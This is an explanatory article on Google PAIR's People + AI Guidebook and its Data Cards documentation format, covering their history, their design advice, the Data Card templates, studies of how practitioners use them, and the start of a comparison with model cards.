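# Google's People + AI Guidebook and Data Cards

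## What are the People + AI Guidebook and Data Cards, and why did Google make them?

The People + AI Guidebook is a free online collection of advice from Google for teams building products with artificial intelligence (AI). It covers the parts of a product that users experience, including what the AI is for, how much to explain about how it works, and what happens after a mistake. Data Cards are structured summaries of datasets, the collections of examples that developers use to train and test AI models. Each card describes one dataset's origins, how it was made, its contents, its intended uses and its limits. A companion toolkit, the Data Cards Playbook, offers workshops, frameworks and advice for teams that want to write them.

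People + AI Research (PAIR), a Google team that studies how people build and use AI, created both the Guidebook and Data Cards. It made the Data Cards Playbook with another Google team called Technology, AI, Society, and Culture, according to *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Dixon and Terry, 2023).

### PAIR and its place in Google

PAIR began on 10 July 2017. In *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) announced an initiative that would draw on researchers from across Google "to study and redesign the ways people interact with AI systems". They led the new team and worked at Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI research groups. The team had 12 full-time staff and two outside collaborators, from Harvard and MIT, according to Engadget's *Google's 'PAIR' project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017).

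The founders divided the work by audience. Engineers and researchers needed tools and teaching materials. Professionals such as doctors, farmers and musicians might get help from AI at work, and everyday users should benefit from the technology too. Wattenberg and Viégas suggested treating AI as a design material, and their planned work included guidelines for designing AI interfaces. The Guidebook followed two years later.

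On the day PAIR was announced, it also released Facets, two visualization tools that show engineers what is in their training data. Wattenberg and Viégas explained that training data "can often be a source of opacity and confusion", and that machine learning engineers have to debug their data as well as their code. Data Cards, which came several years later, cover what engineers can't learn by inspecting the data with tools like Facets.

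In May 2023 PAIR was part of the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team within Google Research, and Lucas Dixon and Michael Terry co-led it. In April 2024 Pichai announced in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that he was moving the Responsible AI teams in Research to Google DeepMind, the company's central AI laboratory, to bring them closer to the people building the models. He did not mention PAIR by name, but the affiliations of its staff suggest that at least part of it moved too. According to one version of Dixon's Google Research staff profile, *Lucas Dixon*, he works at Google DeepMind and still co-leads PAIR.

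Work under PAIR's name has continued since the move. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presented an open-source platform for live experiments in which people and AI agents talk and make decisions together. Five of the seven authors list Google DeepMind as their employer, and the code is in PAIR's public repository. But the leadership has changed. Dixon's current Google Research profile lists the PAIR post among previous jobs. On its website, in *We are Designers*, PAIR still describes itself as a multidisciplinary team at Google, without naming a division. It is hard to tell from outside how many people now work under the name.

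### Products that err, and data without its history

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Its makers assemble a training dataset, such as a few million photographs, and for many tasks people label it, for example by drawing a box around each object and noting what the object is. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree well with those labels. The finished model can then label a photograph that nobody has labelled, and that label is called a prediction. One such dataset, Open Images, which Google released in 2016, contains about 9 million images, with labels for thousands of kinds of object and boxes for 600 classes, according to Schumann and Ricco (2021) in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations*.

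Predictions are estimates, and some are wrong. Users cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to warn them, because a model can be very confident and completely mistaken. Dixon and Terry report that PAIR devoted one of its interactive essays to this problem. The behaviour also changes over time, because makers retrain their models on new data and some products adapt to what their users do.

AI is hard to design with. A button in ordinary software does the same thing on every press, and if it doesn't, an engineer can usually find the fault and fix it. An app that sorts photographs by who is in them will sometimes put a stranger in the family album, and testing can't reveal every such mistake before release. Someone has to decide what the user sees when this happens, whether the user can correct it, and whether the correction goes back into the model. Someone also has to prepare users for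 updates that change the results they are used to. Designers had few established practices for handling these problems. Whether AI was a material, a tool or both was still an open question at a roundtable that Google Design, the company's design publication, held in connection with the Guidebook.

People who reuse a dataset have a different problem. They receive the photographs and labels, but not the labellers' instructions, the reasons some pictures were left out, or the purpose of the collection. Choices like these can limit what a dataset is useful for. The labels in Open Images, for example, covered a great many objects, but Schumann and Ricco point out that they did not concentrate on sensitive attributes of people. Researchers need such attributes to test whether a model works worse for some groups than for others, so the dataset worked well for recognising objects but was a poor fit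 for that kind of test.

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) gives a more telling example. A research team had people label images from Open Images with perceived gender presentation and age range. Nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". Google's internal reviewers saw that figure in the team's Data Card and could not tell whether it was acceptable. It might have meant careless labelling, blurred faces, or a sensible rule against guessing. Their questions led to others about when labellers were supposed to choose "unknown", and they learned that high shares of unknowns were fairly typical of this sort of data. Anyone with the dataset could have counted the unknowns, but the criteria for using that label were remembered by the people who had made the dataset or recorded in their working documents. The paper says this kind of context "cannot be inferred from the dataset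 directly".

According to *The Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna and Zaldivar, 2022), such knowledge is also spread across teams, individuals and time, which makes it easy to lose when a dataset passes to people who did not help make it. Pushkarna and Zaldivar link the urgency to large multipurpose models, because a team may then be relying on data that someone else collected for a different task.

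Google's researchers found existing documentation inadequate. Pushkarna and colleagues gathered 30 experts from 16 teams at the company for three days of exercises. Some participants made datasets, while others used or reviewed them. They could not name any exemplary documentation, but they readily gave bad examples. Across the wider set of studies, people complained that documents meant to provide transparency were themselves opaque, full of technical language that assumed the reader's background. This evidence concerns one very large company's own habits, and the researchers who gathered it were developing a remedy. It explains why they focused on who would read a card and what that reader had to decide, as well as on recording more facts.

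### The Guidebook's editions

Google PAIR first published the *People + AI Guidebook* on 8 May 2019 for product managers and user experience (UX) professionals, who design how people use a product. Its six chapters followed the order of product development: finding a user need that AI could meet, working with data, introducing the product to users, explaining it, gathering feedback and handling errors. Each chapter came with a worksheet. PAIR based its recommendations on academic research and input from more than a hundred people, including members of Google's product teams and outside experts.

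PAIR also taught the material in person. In *Designing Human-Centered AI Products*, Dang, Fisher and Polonski (2020) advertised a workshop at a design conference that February and told potential participants that Google's product teams had been using the Guidebook over the past year. This claim about internal use comes from PAIR itself, which gave no figures to support it.

The second edition is dated 18 May 2021. Google PAIR updated the six chapters and added a set of design patterns as a quicker way into them. A design pattern is a short, reusable piece of design advice, with examples of what to do and what to avoid. Google Design's *I/O 2021* (2021) reports 23 patterns and names developers and data scientists alongside designers as contributors. Readers find the patterns through questions about their work. Google's tutorial *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook* lists seven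 questions, from when to use AI at all to how to support users when something goes wrong. One is how to build a dataset responsibly, so by then the Guidebook touched on a subject that Data Cards also cover.

The same edition added case studies, in which product teams described their own experience, and a workshop kit. The kit can be used for anything from a brief session to a full design sprint, which is a short, intensive period of group work on one problem. It also covers data. Google PAIR's *Guidebook Workshop Facilitator Guide* describes the collection, labelling and maintenance of data as "often-overlooked but critical", and includes an exercise in which participants write the good and bad headlines that their handling of data might lead to.

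Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code on request, came later. In *The rulebook for designing AI experiences*, Czerna (2026) reports that IBM researchers argued in 2024 that most design guidance, including Google's and Microsoft's, had developed around AI that classifies, ranks or predicts. Designers of those systems help users judge an output, but users of generative AI need help shaping a draft, which may differ each time they make the same request.

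PAIR had revised the Guidebook by the middle of May 2024. At that year's Google I/O, the company's developer conference, a session on generative AI products taught practices from what Google's *People-centered AI* calls the "recently updated" Guidebook. One of the two speakers was Mahima Pushkarna, the first author of the Data Cards paper. The recording, Google for Developers' *Best practices for designing generative AI products* (2024), was published on 16 May. These sources don't establish the exact date of the revision, whereas the two earlier editions carry exact dates. PAIR now keeps the 2021 text at a separate address marked "v2".

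The clearest addition is a set of five principles. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), an entry in an online collection of such lists, reproduces them as they stood in August 2025:

- Design for the appropriate level of user autonomy.
- Align AI with real-world behaviors.
- Treat safety as an evolving endeavor.
- Adapt AI with user feedback.
- Create helpful AI that enhances work and play.

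The 2019 Guidebook had a chapter on feedback but none on safety. According to the new text, teams should expect users to apply a product to tasks and fields it wasn't planned for, which fits a general-purpose chatbot better than a photo sorter. The revision seems to have added principles to the existing Guidebook rather than replaced it. When Czerna described the Guidebook in April 2026, it still had its six thematic chapters and worksheets, and Czerna wrote that PAIR had begun its work on generative AI but that many questions remained open.

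### How Data Cards developed

Data Cards were developed through use at Google before a paper described them. Over 24 months, Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 teams at the company, ranging from four people to more than twenty, and produced 22 cards for datasets of various types, including images, text, tables, audio and video. The researchers watched how each team gathered its information and what later users of the data asked for, and changed the format as they went.

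The work became public in 2021. PAIR's public code repository for the Playbook dates from 4 March of that year, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Google's researchers also ran a series of workshops at the 2021 meeting of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and later used what they learned in the Playbook. One early public card describes a set of 100,000 images of people drawn from Open Images. Google's *Open Images Extended* (2021) lists May 2021 as the first release and dates the end of labelling to around the start of 2020.

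Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, all at Google Research, circulated *Data Cards* in April 2022, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of FAccT, which met in Seoul from 21 to 24 June. They offered the format as a complement to other documentation, including the model card, a short document that describes what a trained model is for, how its makers evaluated it and where it fails.

Even with a published format, other organisations still had to work out what their readers needed to know and who would supply that information. Pushkarna and Zaldivar released the Playbook on 17 November 2022 to help them do this. By then, fifteen Google teams had used the templates. The authors had helped whenever a team got stuck and had turned the workarounds into general advice. The toolkit's website, Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook*, provides a full template that any team can fill in. PAIR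 was still changing the code behind the Playbook on 31 May 2024, two weeks after the Google I/O session on the revised Guidebook.

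## What does the Guidebook tell product teams to do, and does it help them?

### Deciding what AI should do

The Guidebook starts with whether a product needs AI. According to the first chapter, Google PAIR's *User Needs*, a simple rule will often work as well as a model or better, and a rule is easier to build, explain, debug and maintain. Teams should find out what people need help with, by talking to them and mapping how they do the task now, before asking whether AI can solve the problem in a unique way.

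PAIR lists eight situations in which AI is probably the better choice and six in which it probably isn't. AI suits making personal recommendations, forecasting, understanding everyday language, and detecting rare events whose pattern keeps changing, such as card fraud. It is a poor fit for a "Cancel" button, which people need to find in the same place every time, or for a standard payment form. It is also a poor fit where one bad error outweighs many small gains, such as when a navigation guide suggests an off-road route to save a few seconds.

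A team that chooses AI must then decide whether to automate a task or augment it, which means helping people do it themselves. PAIR recommends automation for work that is dull, dangerous or beyond people's abilities. It recommends augmentation where people enjoy the task, feel responsible for the result, face high stakes or want something they can't easily describe. The same person may want both, using a rice cooker's automatic setting on a busy weekday and making sushi rice by hand at the weekend. Even when a task is automated, people should almost always be able to preview, edit or undo the result.

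### Choosing which errors to accept

A model that sorts things into two classes can raise a false alarm (a false positive) or miss a real case (a false negative). Google PAIR treats the balance between these errors as a design decision for the whole team, because it affects users. The chapter covers this balance under the heading of the "reward function", the formula that determines which predictions count as right or wrong.

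Two measures describe the balance. If TP is the number of real cases the model catches, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the model detects. Suppose a plant app checks 1,000 photos, 50 of which show poisonous plants. Its makers can choose a strict setting, which gives a warning only when the model's confidence is fairly high, or a loose one.

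| Setting | Warnings | Correct warnings | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 36 | 4 | 14 | 36/40 = 90% | 36/50 = 72% |
| Loose | 120 | 48 | 72 | 2 | 48/120 = 40% | 48/50 = 96% |

The strict setting makes 18 errors and the loose one 74, so a team that counted all errors equally would choose the strict one. PAIR warns against weighting errors equally by default, because the weights are unlikely to match the consequences for users. In the plant app, a false alarm leads someone to leave a harmless plant alone, while a miss could lead someone to eat a poisonous one. The loose setting avoids 12 misses but adds 68 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm (68/12 ≈ 5.7). A miss is surely that much worse for people who pick wild plants to eat.

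Three in five of the loose setting's warnings are wrong, so people may learn to ignore them, and the sum doesn't account for this. PAIR advises teams to test the balance with users, since showing less certain results can raise trust in one product and lower it in another.

The chapter's worksheet, Google PAIR's *User Needs + Defining Success*, allows about an hour for this exercise. The team lists examples of each kind of outcome, then completes one sentence stating whether it will favour precision or recall and how users benefit, and a second stating what users will lose by that choice. The second sentence is probably more useful, because a team can easily agree on a benefit without noticing what users lose.

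In the next exercise, the team agrees on a measure of success, a threshold, and what it will do if the product crosses it. In Google PAIR's example, the makers of a running app check their model if users reject more than 20% of its suggested playlists and routes. Teams also have to consider whether the measure will still indicate success on day 1,000. An app that maximises sharing may seem successful at first but later send its users too many notifications.

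### From data to mistakes

The Guidebook's second chapter is about data. Google's tutorial on the second edition applies the chapter to a film app whose users want to spend less time finding films they'll like. The team works out from this need that it requires viewing histories, film information, ratings, reviews and a record of which suggestions viewers accepted. One design pattern is to avoid data that is too tidy. If people will use the product with blurry phone photos, the training set should include blurry photos. For the film app, this means keeping reviews with spelling mistakes and emojis.

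A product team has to set people's expectations before they use the product. A mental model is a person's idea of what a product does and how it works, and marketing can inflate it. Google PAIR's *Mental Models* advises teams to be open from the start about what the product can and can't do, and to mention that it may need feedback to improve. The matching design pattern is to emphasise how the app will benefit users and avoid emphasising the underlying technology. For example, the makers of a plant app might write "Find out what's growing in your garden" instead of "Powered by our most advanced neural network" (both lines are invented). The second line gives people no idea of what the app can do or when it might fail.

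PAIR wants explanations to help users trust a product as much as it deserves, which sometimes means trusting it less. One pattern is to explain "for understanding, not completeness", giving people only what they need for their next decision. Google's film app, for example, shows three popular reviews with a recommendation and highlights the words that contributed most to their positive tone. The highlights may help someone choose a film, but they show why other people liked it and reveal little about why the system picked it for this viewer.

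A team can also show how confident the model is, either as a number or, as Google's tutorial does, by listing the most likely options in order. PAIR cautions that some users find confidence displays hard to understand and advises testing them early. The team also needs to check that the model's confidence is justified.

The last two chapters cover feedback and errors, which overlap because users partly decide what counts as an error. The film app has failed if it recommends something that is no longer in its catalogue, but a viewer may also see an error when it recommends a film they have already seen and disliked, even if the software worked as its engineers intended. The viewer should be able to reject the suggestion, and the app should confirm that it received the feedback and say when results will change. After any failure, the app should offer people a next step.

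The revised Guidebook's explanations of its five principles, as copied at Design Principles FTW, go further than the older chapters in places. On autonomy, PAIR tells teams to consider how much effort it takes to steer the system, as well as whether people want to delegate the task. On real-world behaviour, it warns that people's use of AI can differ in surprising ways from standard tests and training data. For safety, it calls for safeguards in both the model and the interface, matched to different levels of risk. Under helpfulness, PAIR concedes that AI's efficiency gains "aren't always assured, cheaper, or enjoyable". This advice is fairly general, and a team would still need the patterns and worksheets to turn it into decisions.

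### What practitioners do with it

*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of the Guidebook in use. The researchers, who had ties to Google, interviewed 31 practitioners from 23 product teams at 14 organisations. Sixteen of the practitioners worked at Google. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the researchers asked people to describe a recent case in which they had used the guidance.

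People often used the Guidebook to teach their colleagues, although the researchers had mainly expected to hear about product design. One person had given a talk based on it to 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and a few had built internal courses around its chapters. Seven people with no AI experience had used it to teach themselves. Others valued the shared vocabulary, because designers and engineers had been using the same words for different things.

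The Guidebook also helped people win arguments. A product manager explained that without principles to point to, a design recommendation can look like personal taste. When data scientists asked one user researcher how far some interview findings could be generalised, the researcher was glad to have the Guidebook to cite alongside the academic literature. The Guidebook can therefore help people persuade their colleagues whether or not its advice is right.

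Teams also used the Guidebook more directly. On a medical diagnosis team, a designer had colleagues separately fill in a worksheet on who the product was for and what those users would gain. The team then had to resolve the differences in their answers. Nearly everyone in the study had used the design patterns, but many found the examples too far from their own work. One designer wanted examples from medical imaging because medicine in general was too broad. Another pointed out that when a request is unclear, a voice assistant should repeat it back, while a chatbot should offer several options.

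Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidance, using the Guidebook as a benchmark. Yildirim and colleagues see this as a reason to make such resources easier to adapt. Much of the Guidebook's influence may pass through teams' internal guidance, which outsiders never see.

Participants used the chapter on data least. Most said this was because they worked with models that someone else had already trained. Of the 20 participants who were not in lead roles, only three had helped collect the initial training data. So the people responsible for a product's design often inherit other people's choices about data, a problem that dataset documentation addresses more directly than the Guidebook does.

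The main complaint was that help came too late. One user researcher felt that the Guidebook was about "optimizing a design you already have". Its first chapter is about finding the right problem, but a product manager described an even earlier step, in which a team has to learn what sorts of problem machine learning could solve. To fill this gap, some participants had made their own lists of what AI can do, such as recommend, predict or automate, with examples of how each might help a customer.

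Teams wasted work when they got the problem wrong. Data scientists on one search product had been trying to predict when the last result would load, but user research then showed that people cared only about the first three. Six participants recalled projects that had failed or been cancelled and wished they had spent more time defining the problem. Not everyone had that chance. One designer said that many projects arrived "pre-baked with machine learning", so teams could rarely ask whether to use AI.

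Separate research supports this complaint. For *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 professionals at 14 organisations, including engineers and data scientists, whom Yildirim's team had been unable to recruit. They found that work on AI products rarely begins with users' needs, because designers struggle to specify an AI experience in advance and more often shape a product around something a model can already do. In the more successful teams, designers and engineers delayed committing to a solution and shared technical details they would normally keep within their own groups. Many teams therefore can't follow the Guidebook's ideal order of work, which starts with a user need and then moves to a model.

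The complaints about the Guidebook in Yildirim and colleagues' interviews are more persuasive than the praise, given who took part in the study and who ran and funded it. The researchers recruited only people who had already used the Guidebook, and all of them said they had become advocates for it. Nearly all were designers or product managers. Google funded the study, and its legal department took part in reviewing the manuscript. Two of the researchers had worked on the Guidebook, although they did not conduct the interviews.

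Participants often believed that the guidance had improved their products, and mentioned higher adoption or user satisfaction. But six had difficulty measuring its effect, and the researchers had not set out to test it. The researchers suggest using factorial surveys, in which people judge product descriptions that differ in chosen features, to evaluate a design before building it. The study gives good evidence that keen users find uses for the Guidebook, but it doesn't show whether their products turned out better than they would have otherwise.

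### Comparison with other guidelines

Microsoft and Apple published their own guidelines within weeks of Google's in 2019. In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) counted 18 guidelines from Microsoft, 59 from Apple and 113 in the Guidebook. Microsoft's researchers had condensed about 168 candidates and then asked practitioners to assess whether the results were clear and applicable. Google cited more academic literature than Apple but published no comparable user study. Microsoft's evidence is therefore better, but clear and applicable guidelines don't necessarily improve products.

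Nearly 40% of Microsoft's guidelines concerned mental models, while Google gave training data and the training process far more attention than the other two companies did. The Guidebook's most distinctive material is thus close to what the practitioners in Yildirim's study used least.

The three companies offered little guidance on fairness. Wright and colleagues found only seven fairness guidelines across all three sets, many of them as vague as "Commit to fairness". Google PAIR acknowledges that its advice is not exhaustive and refers readers to Google's other guidance. Czerna reports that research comparing Microsoft's guidelines and PAIR's patterns with the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI found both weak on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, and on environmental and social well-being. Czerna doesn't identify the study, so it is hard to judge how the comparison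 worked. But the finding fits the interviews, in which seven participants described difficulty in reducing bias. Czerna suggests the guidance is weak partly because it is easier to write a design pattern for stating what a system can do than one for making sure it doesn't fail some groups more often.

Generative AI exposed another gap in the Guidebook. According to Czerna, traffic to it rose by 560% between February and August 2023 as teams rushed to build generative products, but PAIR had last updated the text in 2021. The IBM researchers objected to such guidance in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024), and their objection applies directly to the precision and recall exercise. A team can count a model's errors when it classifies plants as poisonous or not, but a letter has no single correct version, so someone first has to decide what counts as an error.

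IBM's researchers proposed principles for this kind of work, including one on results that look plausible but are wrong. PAIR's later principle on autonomy, which covers the effort of steering a system, is close to IBM's advice on helping users shape a draft. Evidence about the revised advice is hard to find. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the Guidebook's original six chapters and repeats the guidance on automation and reward functions without testing it.

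## How is a Data Card designed, filled in and judged?

### Who the format is for

While helping teams at Google write their 22 cards, Pushkarna and colleagues noticed that the same questions kept coming up. They merged these into one template covering 31 themes, from who funded a dataset to how its makers cleaned it and what its technical terms mean. Nine people from outside the company, in fields such as law, policy and academia, marked up printed drafts. The researchers also surveyed 191 employees about which themes mattered most to them, and the answers varied by job and type of data. The paper doesn't include the rankings, so an outside team that wants a shorter template has to decide which themes to drop.

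Pushkarna and colleagues distinguish producers, who make a dataset or its documentation, from agents, who read the documentation to decide how to use the data. Agents include engineers choosing training data, as well as lawyers, policy experts and ethics reviewers who may never open the dataset. Producers tended to imagine a reader with deep technical knowledge who had worked with similar data, but few agents were like that. When readers differ in expertise, whoever understands the dataset best tends to make the decision, and the others drop out of the discussion. The researchers therefore want a card to work for the least expert agent while letting specialists find more detail.

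The cards aren't meant for people who use the finished product. If someone using a translation app wants to know what happens to the sentences they type, or to stop the company from keeping them, the app should provide the explanation and controls. Even agents may struggle with a card on their own, since the cards are designed for readers who can ask a technical colleague for help.

### Blocks, rows and three depths of question

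The smallest unit of a card is a block, which has a title, a question, instructions and a space for the answer. The answer may be a sentence, a number, a choice from a list, a table or a chart. Blocks on the same theme sit side by side in a row, with the most general information on the left and the most detailed on the right. Rows form sections, such as "Dataset Overview". In a finished card, producers usually keep only the titles and answers. A reader can skim down the left side and read across only where they want more detail.

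The questions come at three depths, which the researchers name after optical instruments. Telescopes are broad questions that apply to many datasets, periscopes cover details of the dataset at hand, and microscopes cover the decisions and reasons behind it. The paper's example is sensitive human attributes, such as age, religion or disability. Pushkarna and colleagues also reprint the card for the Open Images dataset described earlier, with its gender and age labels. That card has answers at each depth:

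| Depth | Question | Answer for the image dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Does the dataset contain sensitive human attributes? | Yes, gender and age. |
| Periscope | Did the makers collect them on purpose? | Yes, both. |
| Microscope | Why are they there, and how might they affect the dataset's use? | They help researchers test whether models are fair. They record a stranger's impression, so nobody should use them to build gender or age classifiers. |

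Telescope questions are the easiest to answer and the least useful on their own. They help people search a large collection of cards, and a producer who answers "no" to one can skip the follow-up questions. Periscope questions let an agent judge quickly whether a dataset might suit a task. Producers had the most trouble with microscope questions, because they had to put into words things they knew but had never written down.

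The depth of a question largely determines whether software can answer it. Software can supply many periscope answers because it can count images, calculate averages and draw charts, often more accurately than a person would, but it can't recover reasons that nobody recorded. Producers often asked for more automation, which the researchers couldn't offer because their templates were ordinary Google Docs files. Readers, however, strongly opposed automating answers that contain assumptions or reasoning.

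### Following consent through a dataset's life

No template covers every dataset, and some topics come up at several points in a dataset's life. For these cases Pushkarna and colleagues devised OFTEn, a checklist of five stages: origins, factuals, transformations, experience and "n=1", meaning a single example. A team takes a topic and asks who, what, when, where and why at each stage. The researchers show how this works for consent:

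| Stage | What it covers | Questions about consent |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | Planning and collection | Who set the terms, and when do they expire? |
| Factuals | Counts and other measurable facts | How many data points came with consent? |
| Transformations | Cleaning, filtering and labelling | What do the terms let the team do to the data, and when can people withdraw? |
| Experience | Use in research or products | Who can use the data, for what, and when must the team ask for consent again? |
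| n=1 | A concrete example | What does a consent form look like? |

Suppose volunteers let a company record their voices for research. A producer asked only one question about consent would probably describe the form the volunteers signed. The later stages raise harder questions, such as whether the company can use the recordings in a commercial product, and what it should do when someone withdraws after engineers have trained a model. Teams can also use OFTEn to check a finished card for stages its producers have neglected.

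### How reviewers rate a card

At first, two reviewers read each new card. They usually knew how to work with data, or knew the subject, but they had never seen the dataset. Their comments were often too speculative for producers to act on. The researchers then worked with specialists at Google to list 98 concepts that people use to assess datasets and documentation. They set aside 21 about usability and user experience, and grouped the remaining 77 into five dimensions:

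- **Accountability:** whether the producers show that they took responsibility for the dataset and had reasons for their decisions.
- **Utility or use:** whether readers can tell if the dataset suits their task.
- **Quality:** whether the card explains, in terms readers can follow, how rigorous and complete the dataset is.
- **Impact or consequences of use:** whether readers know what to expect, good and bad, if they use the dataset.
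- **Risk and recommendations:** whether readers learn about known risks and limits, and what they could do instead.

For each dimension, a reviewer picks one of five ratings from "poor" to "outstanding", cites evidence and suggests improvements. One reviewer rated a card "average" for utility. The card explained how to access the dataset, but the reviewer couldn't tell what to use it for. The reviewer knew the producers had collected the data to evaluate a particular model, but not what that model did. The reviewer suggested explaining the model and adding examples of suitable uses.

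Producers can act on feedback like this, and several reviewers felt more confident in their assessments. But Pushkarna and colleagues don't report how often independent reviewers agreed, so it is hard to tell how reliable the ratings are. A high rating doesn't mean the data is good, because a frank and thorough account of a flawed dataset should score well.

### Two datasets and their cards

The team behind the image dataset finished it before starting on a card. Because labels about gender and age are easy to misuse, the company's internal reviewers recommended a card to make the acceptable uses clear. The team wrote the card over a few days, mostly by gathering facts from several existing documents.

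Google's published card for the dataset lists 454,331 boxes on 100,000 images. The team added almost 100,000 of those boxes, and 30,474 images contain at least one new box. The paper gives the dataset's size as 100,000 boxes over 30,000 images, which seems to describe only the new boxes. Labellers judged age and gender presentation for both old and new boxes.

When the reviewers questioned the large share of "unknown" age labels, the team traced it mainly to small boxes. About 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the image, so labellers were often looking at tiny figures. The team added a section on box size to the card. Of the boxes with both age and gender marked unknown, 48.5% were that small, compared with 17.2% of those with an answer for both. This supports the team's explanation but doesn't fully account for the unknowns, since just over half of the boxes with both labels unknown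 were larger. The card also mentions people who are partly hidden.

The paper reports no change to the labels themselves, but later readers could see why so many were unknown, and the team worked out new questions for future image datasets. Agents told the team that they found the card useful and asked for templates of their own.

In the other case study, writing the card had more effect on the data. A team had noticed that certain models guessed people's gender from their names. Earlier training datasets contained too few names that were uncommon in English or came from outside America, so the team built a test dataset of Wikipedia biographies from many countries. Documenting it took about 20 hours. To write the card, the team had to state its assumptions and what it didn't know, which made it rethink some design decisions and lengthened the project.

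Experts who discussed the card with the team pointed out that gender was hard to establish from the data. The team agreed to rely on gendered words in each biography, and to use the labels "masculine", "feminine" and, for biographies of groups, "neutral". It also used the card to explain why it had not included non-binary people. Some of these discussions were more about the dataset than the card, and the team noted that they would have been useful at the design stage.

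The evidence for these benefits comes from Pushkarna and colleagues, who designed the format and had also advised on the image card. They describe the evidence as qualitative and anecdotal, and they didn't compare either project with a similar one that had no card. The benefits may have come partly from having outsiders ask questions, which a team could arrange without a card. Pushkarna and colleagues conclude that the biographies dataset became "more principled and intentional", but they don't report whether it became better at detecting errors in models.

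### Where producers went wrong

The researchers worked with more than 18 producers to see how they made and maintained cards, and held ten interviews to check their observations. Producers often started from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template. This was quicker, but it also copied the card's mistakes. Producers also deleted questions that seemed irrelevant, or reworded them to suit their data. These changes could be reasonable for one card, but a producer who later copied that card could not recover a deleted question that had become relevant. When the researchers improved the template, updating the altered copies to match took a lot of work.

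Producers also wrote "N/A" when they weren't sure of an answer. An agent who sees "N/A" beside a question about bias may assume the question doesn't apply, even though nobody has checked.

Both case-study teams left their Data Cards until the end, which made the work seem much greater. Producers generally found new datasets easier to document than earlier versions, often because people had forgotten the details.

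### How the Playbook responds

The Playbook has four modules. Teams use Ask and Inspect to design and test a template, then Answer and Audit to fill in their cards and check them. Pushkarna and Zaldivar announced 33 activities at the launch. Google Research's *Activities* lists 30. Some take less than half an hour, while others take several sessions.

In Ask, a team decides what its cards are for, who will read them and what those readers need to know. In Google Research's *Your Data Card Brief*, people name three circumstances in which making a card would be wasted effort. It seems worth doing this before anyone spends 20 hours on a card. Pushkarna and Zaldivar describe a data operations team at Google that made its own template using early versions of the Ask activities. The team then used its cards to take requests for datasets, collect information from labelling contractors and manage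 approvals, so its documentation grew along with each dataset.

Inspect covers weaknesses in the template. One of its activities, Google Research's *Three Buckets*, is about which answers to automate. The team goes through the whole template with the people who will read its cards, and sorts the questions into three groups:

- **Automate this:** software can supply the answer, and readers need no explanation.
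- **Augment this:** software can supply the answer, but a person must add context.
- **Write this:** only a person can answer.

The team spends 20 minutes on each group and writes guidelines for answering every question in it. For the image dataset, a team might automate the count of boxes. It might put the share of unknown age labels in the "augment" group, so that software calculates the percentage and a person explains when labellers chose "unknown". Someone who helped plan the dataset would have to write down why it includes age. If the original team had done this exercise, its reviewers might have found the explanation for the unknown labels already in the card.

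The Answer module helps producers write for particular readers. Google's *Module 3*, a tutorial on this part of the Playbook, gives the example of a compliance officer and an engineer both deciding whether to use a dataset. The officer looks at its licences, while the engineer looks at the technology behind it. Producers list their readers and the decisions those readers face, then work out how much detail each group needs.

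The same module has advice on most of the failures that the researchers saw. Google Research's *Revisit Your Template* accepts copying an existing card but tells producers to verify what they copy and compare it with a fresh template. Google Research's *Missing Information?* advises teams to keep unanswered questions until the card is ready to publish, then note which ones they left out and why. One public card, for the Turku Hockey Data2Text dataset, has an empty block for technical limitations, so readers can see that they may need to run their own tests.

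Google Research's *Avoid Vague or Non-answers* reserves "N/A" for questions that don't apply to the dataset. Producers should write "unknown" if they haven't tested something, "unavailable" if the information exists but they can't get it, and "inconclusive" if their analysis gave no clear result. Each term comes with a follow-up, so a producer who writes "unknown", for example, should also suggest tests to run or list those already done.

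To prevent late cards, Google Research's *Versioning & Changes* recommends starting the card while planning the dataset and using it as a design document. According to Google Research's *User Guide*, filling in a template can take a few hours, but teams should leave room for at least two or three extra analyses. They should also revisit the card about every six months.

Producers in a hurry can still ignore this advice. Pushkarna and colleagues acknowledge that a card's quality depends on its producers' rigour, and on whether their organisation sets minimum requirements and gives people a reason to do the work well.

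In Audit, teams check their finished cards before publishing them. Google Research's *Dimensions Rubric* turns the five dimensions into a form for two reviewers, with five minutes for each dimension. Teams can also watch people use the card, which is more demanding. Google Research's *Evaluate with Readers* recommends giving a simple task to someone with little knowledge of data and asking them to think aloud as they read, which shows where the text is too dense or confusing. Experts need watching too, because they tend to skim over important information. Readers who had a good experience with a publisher's earlier datasets may trust a new one too readily and miss how it differs.

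## How do Data Cards relate to model cards, and who has adopted them?

A Data Card can help an engineer decide whether to train a model on a dataset, but it can't show how well the finished model works. For that, the engineer needs a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed these in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, more than three years before the Data Cards paper. They recommended that anyone releasing a trained model publish a card of one or two pages with it, in nine sections:

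- **Model details:** who made the model, when, which version it is and what type.
- **Intended use:** what the model is for, who should use it and what it isn't suitable for.
- **Factors:** the groups of people, equipment and conditions that might affect its performance.
- **Metrics:** how the makers measured performance, and why they chose those measures.
- **Evaluation data:** what they tested it on.
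- **Training data:** what it learned from, as far as they can disclose this.
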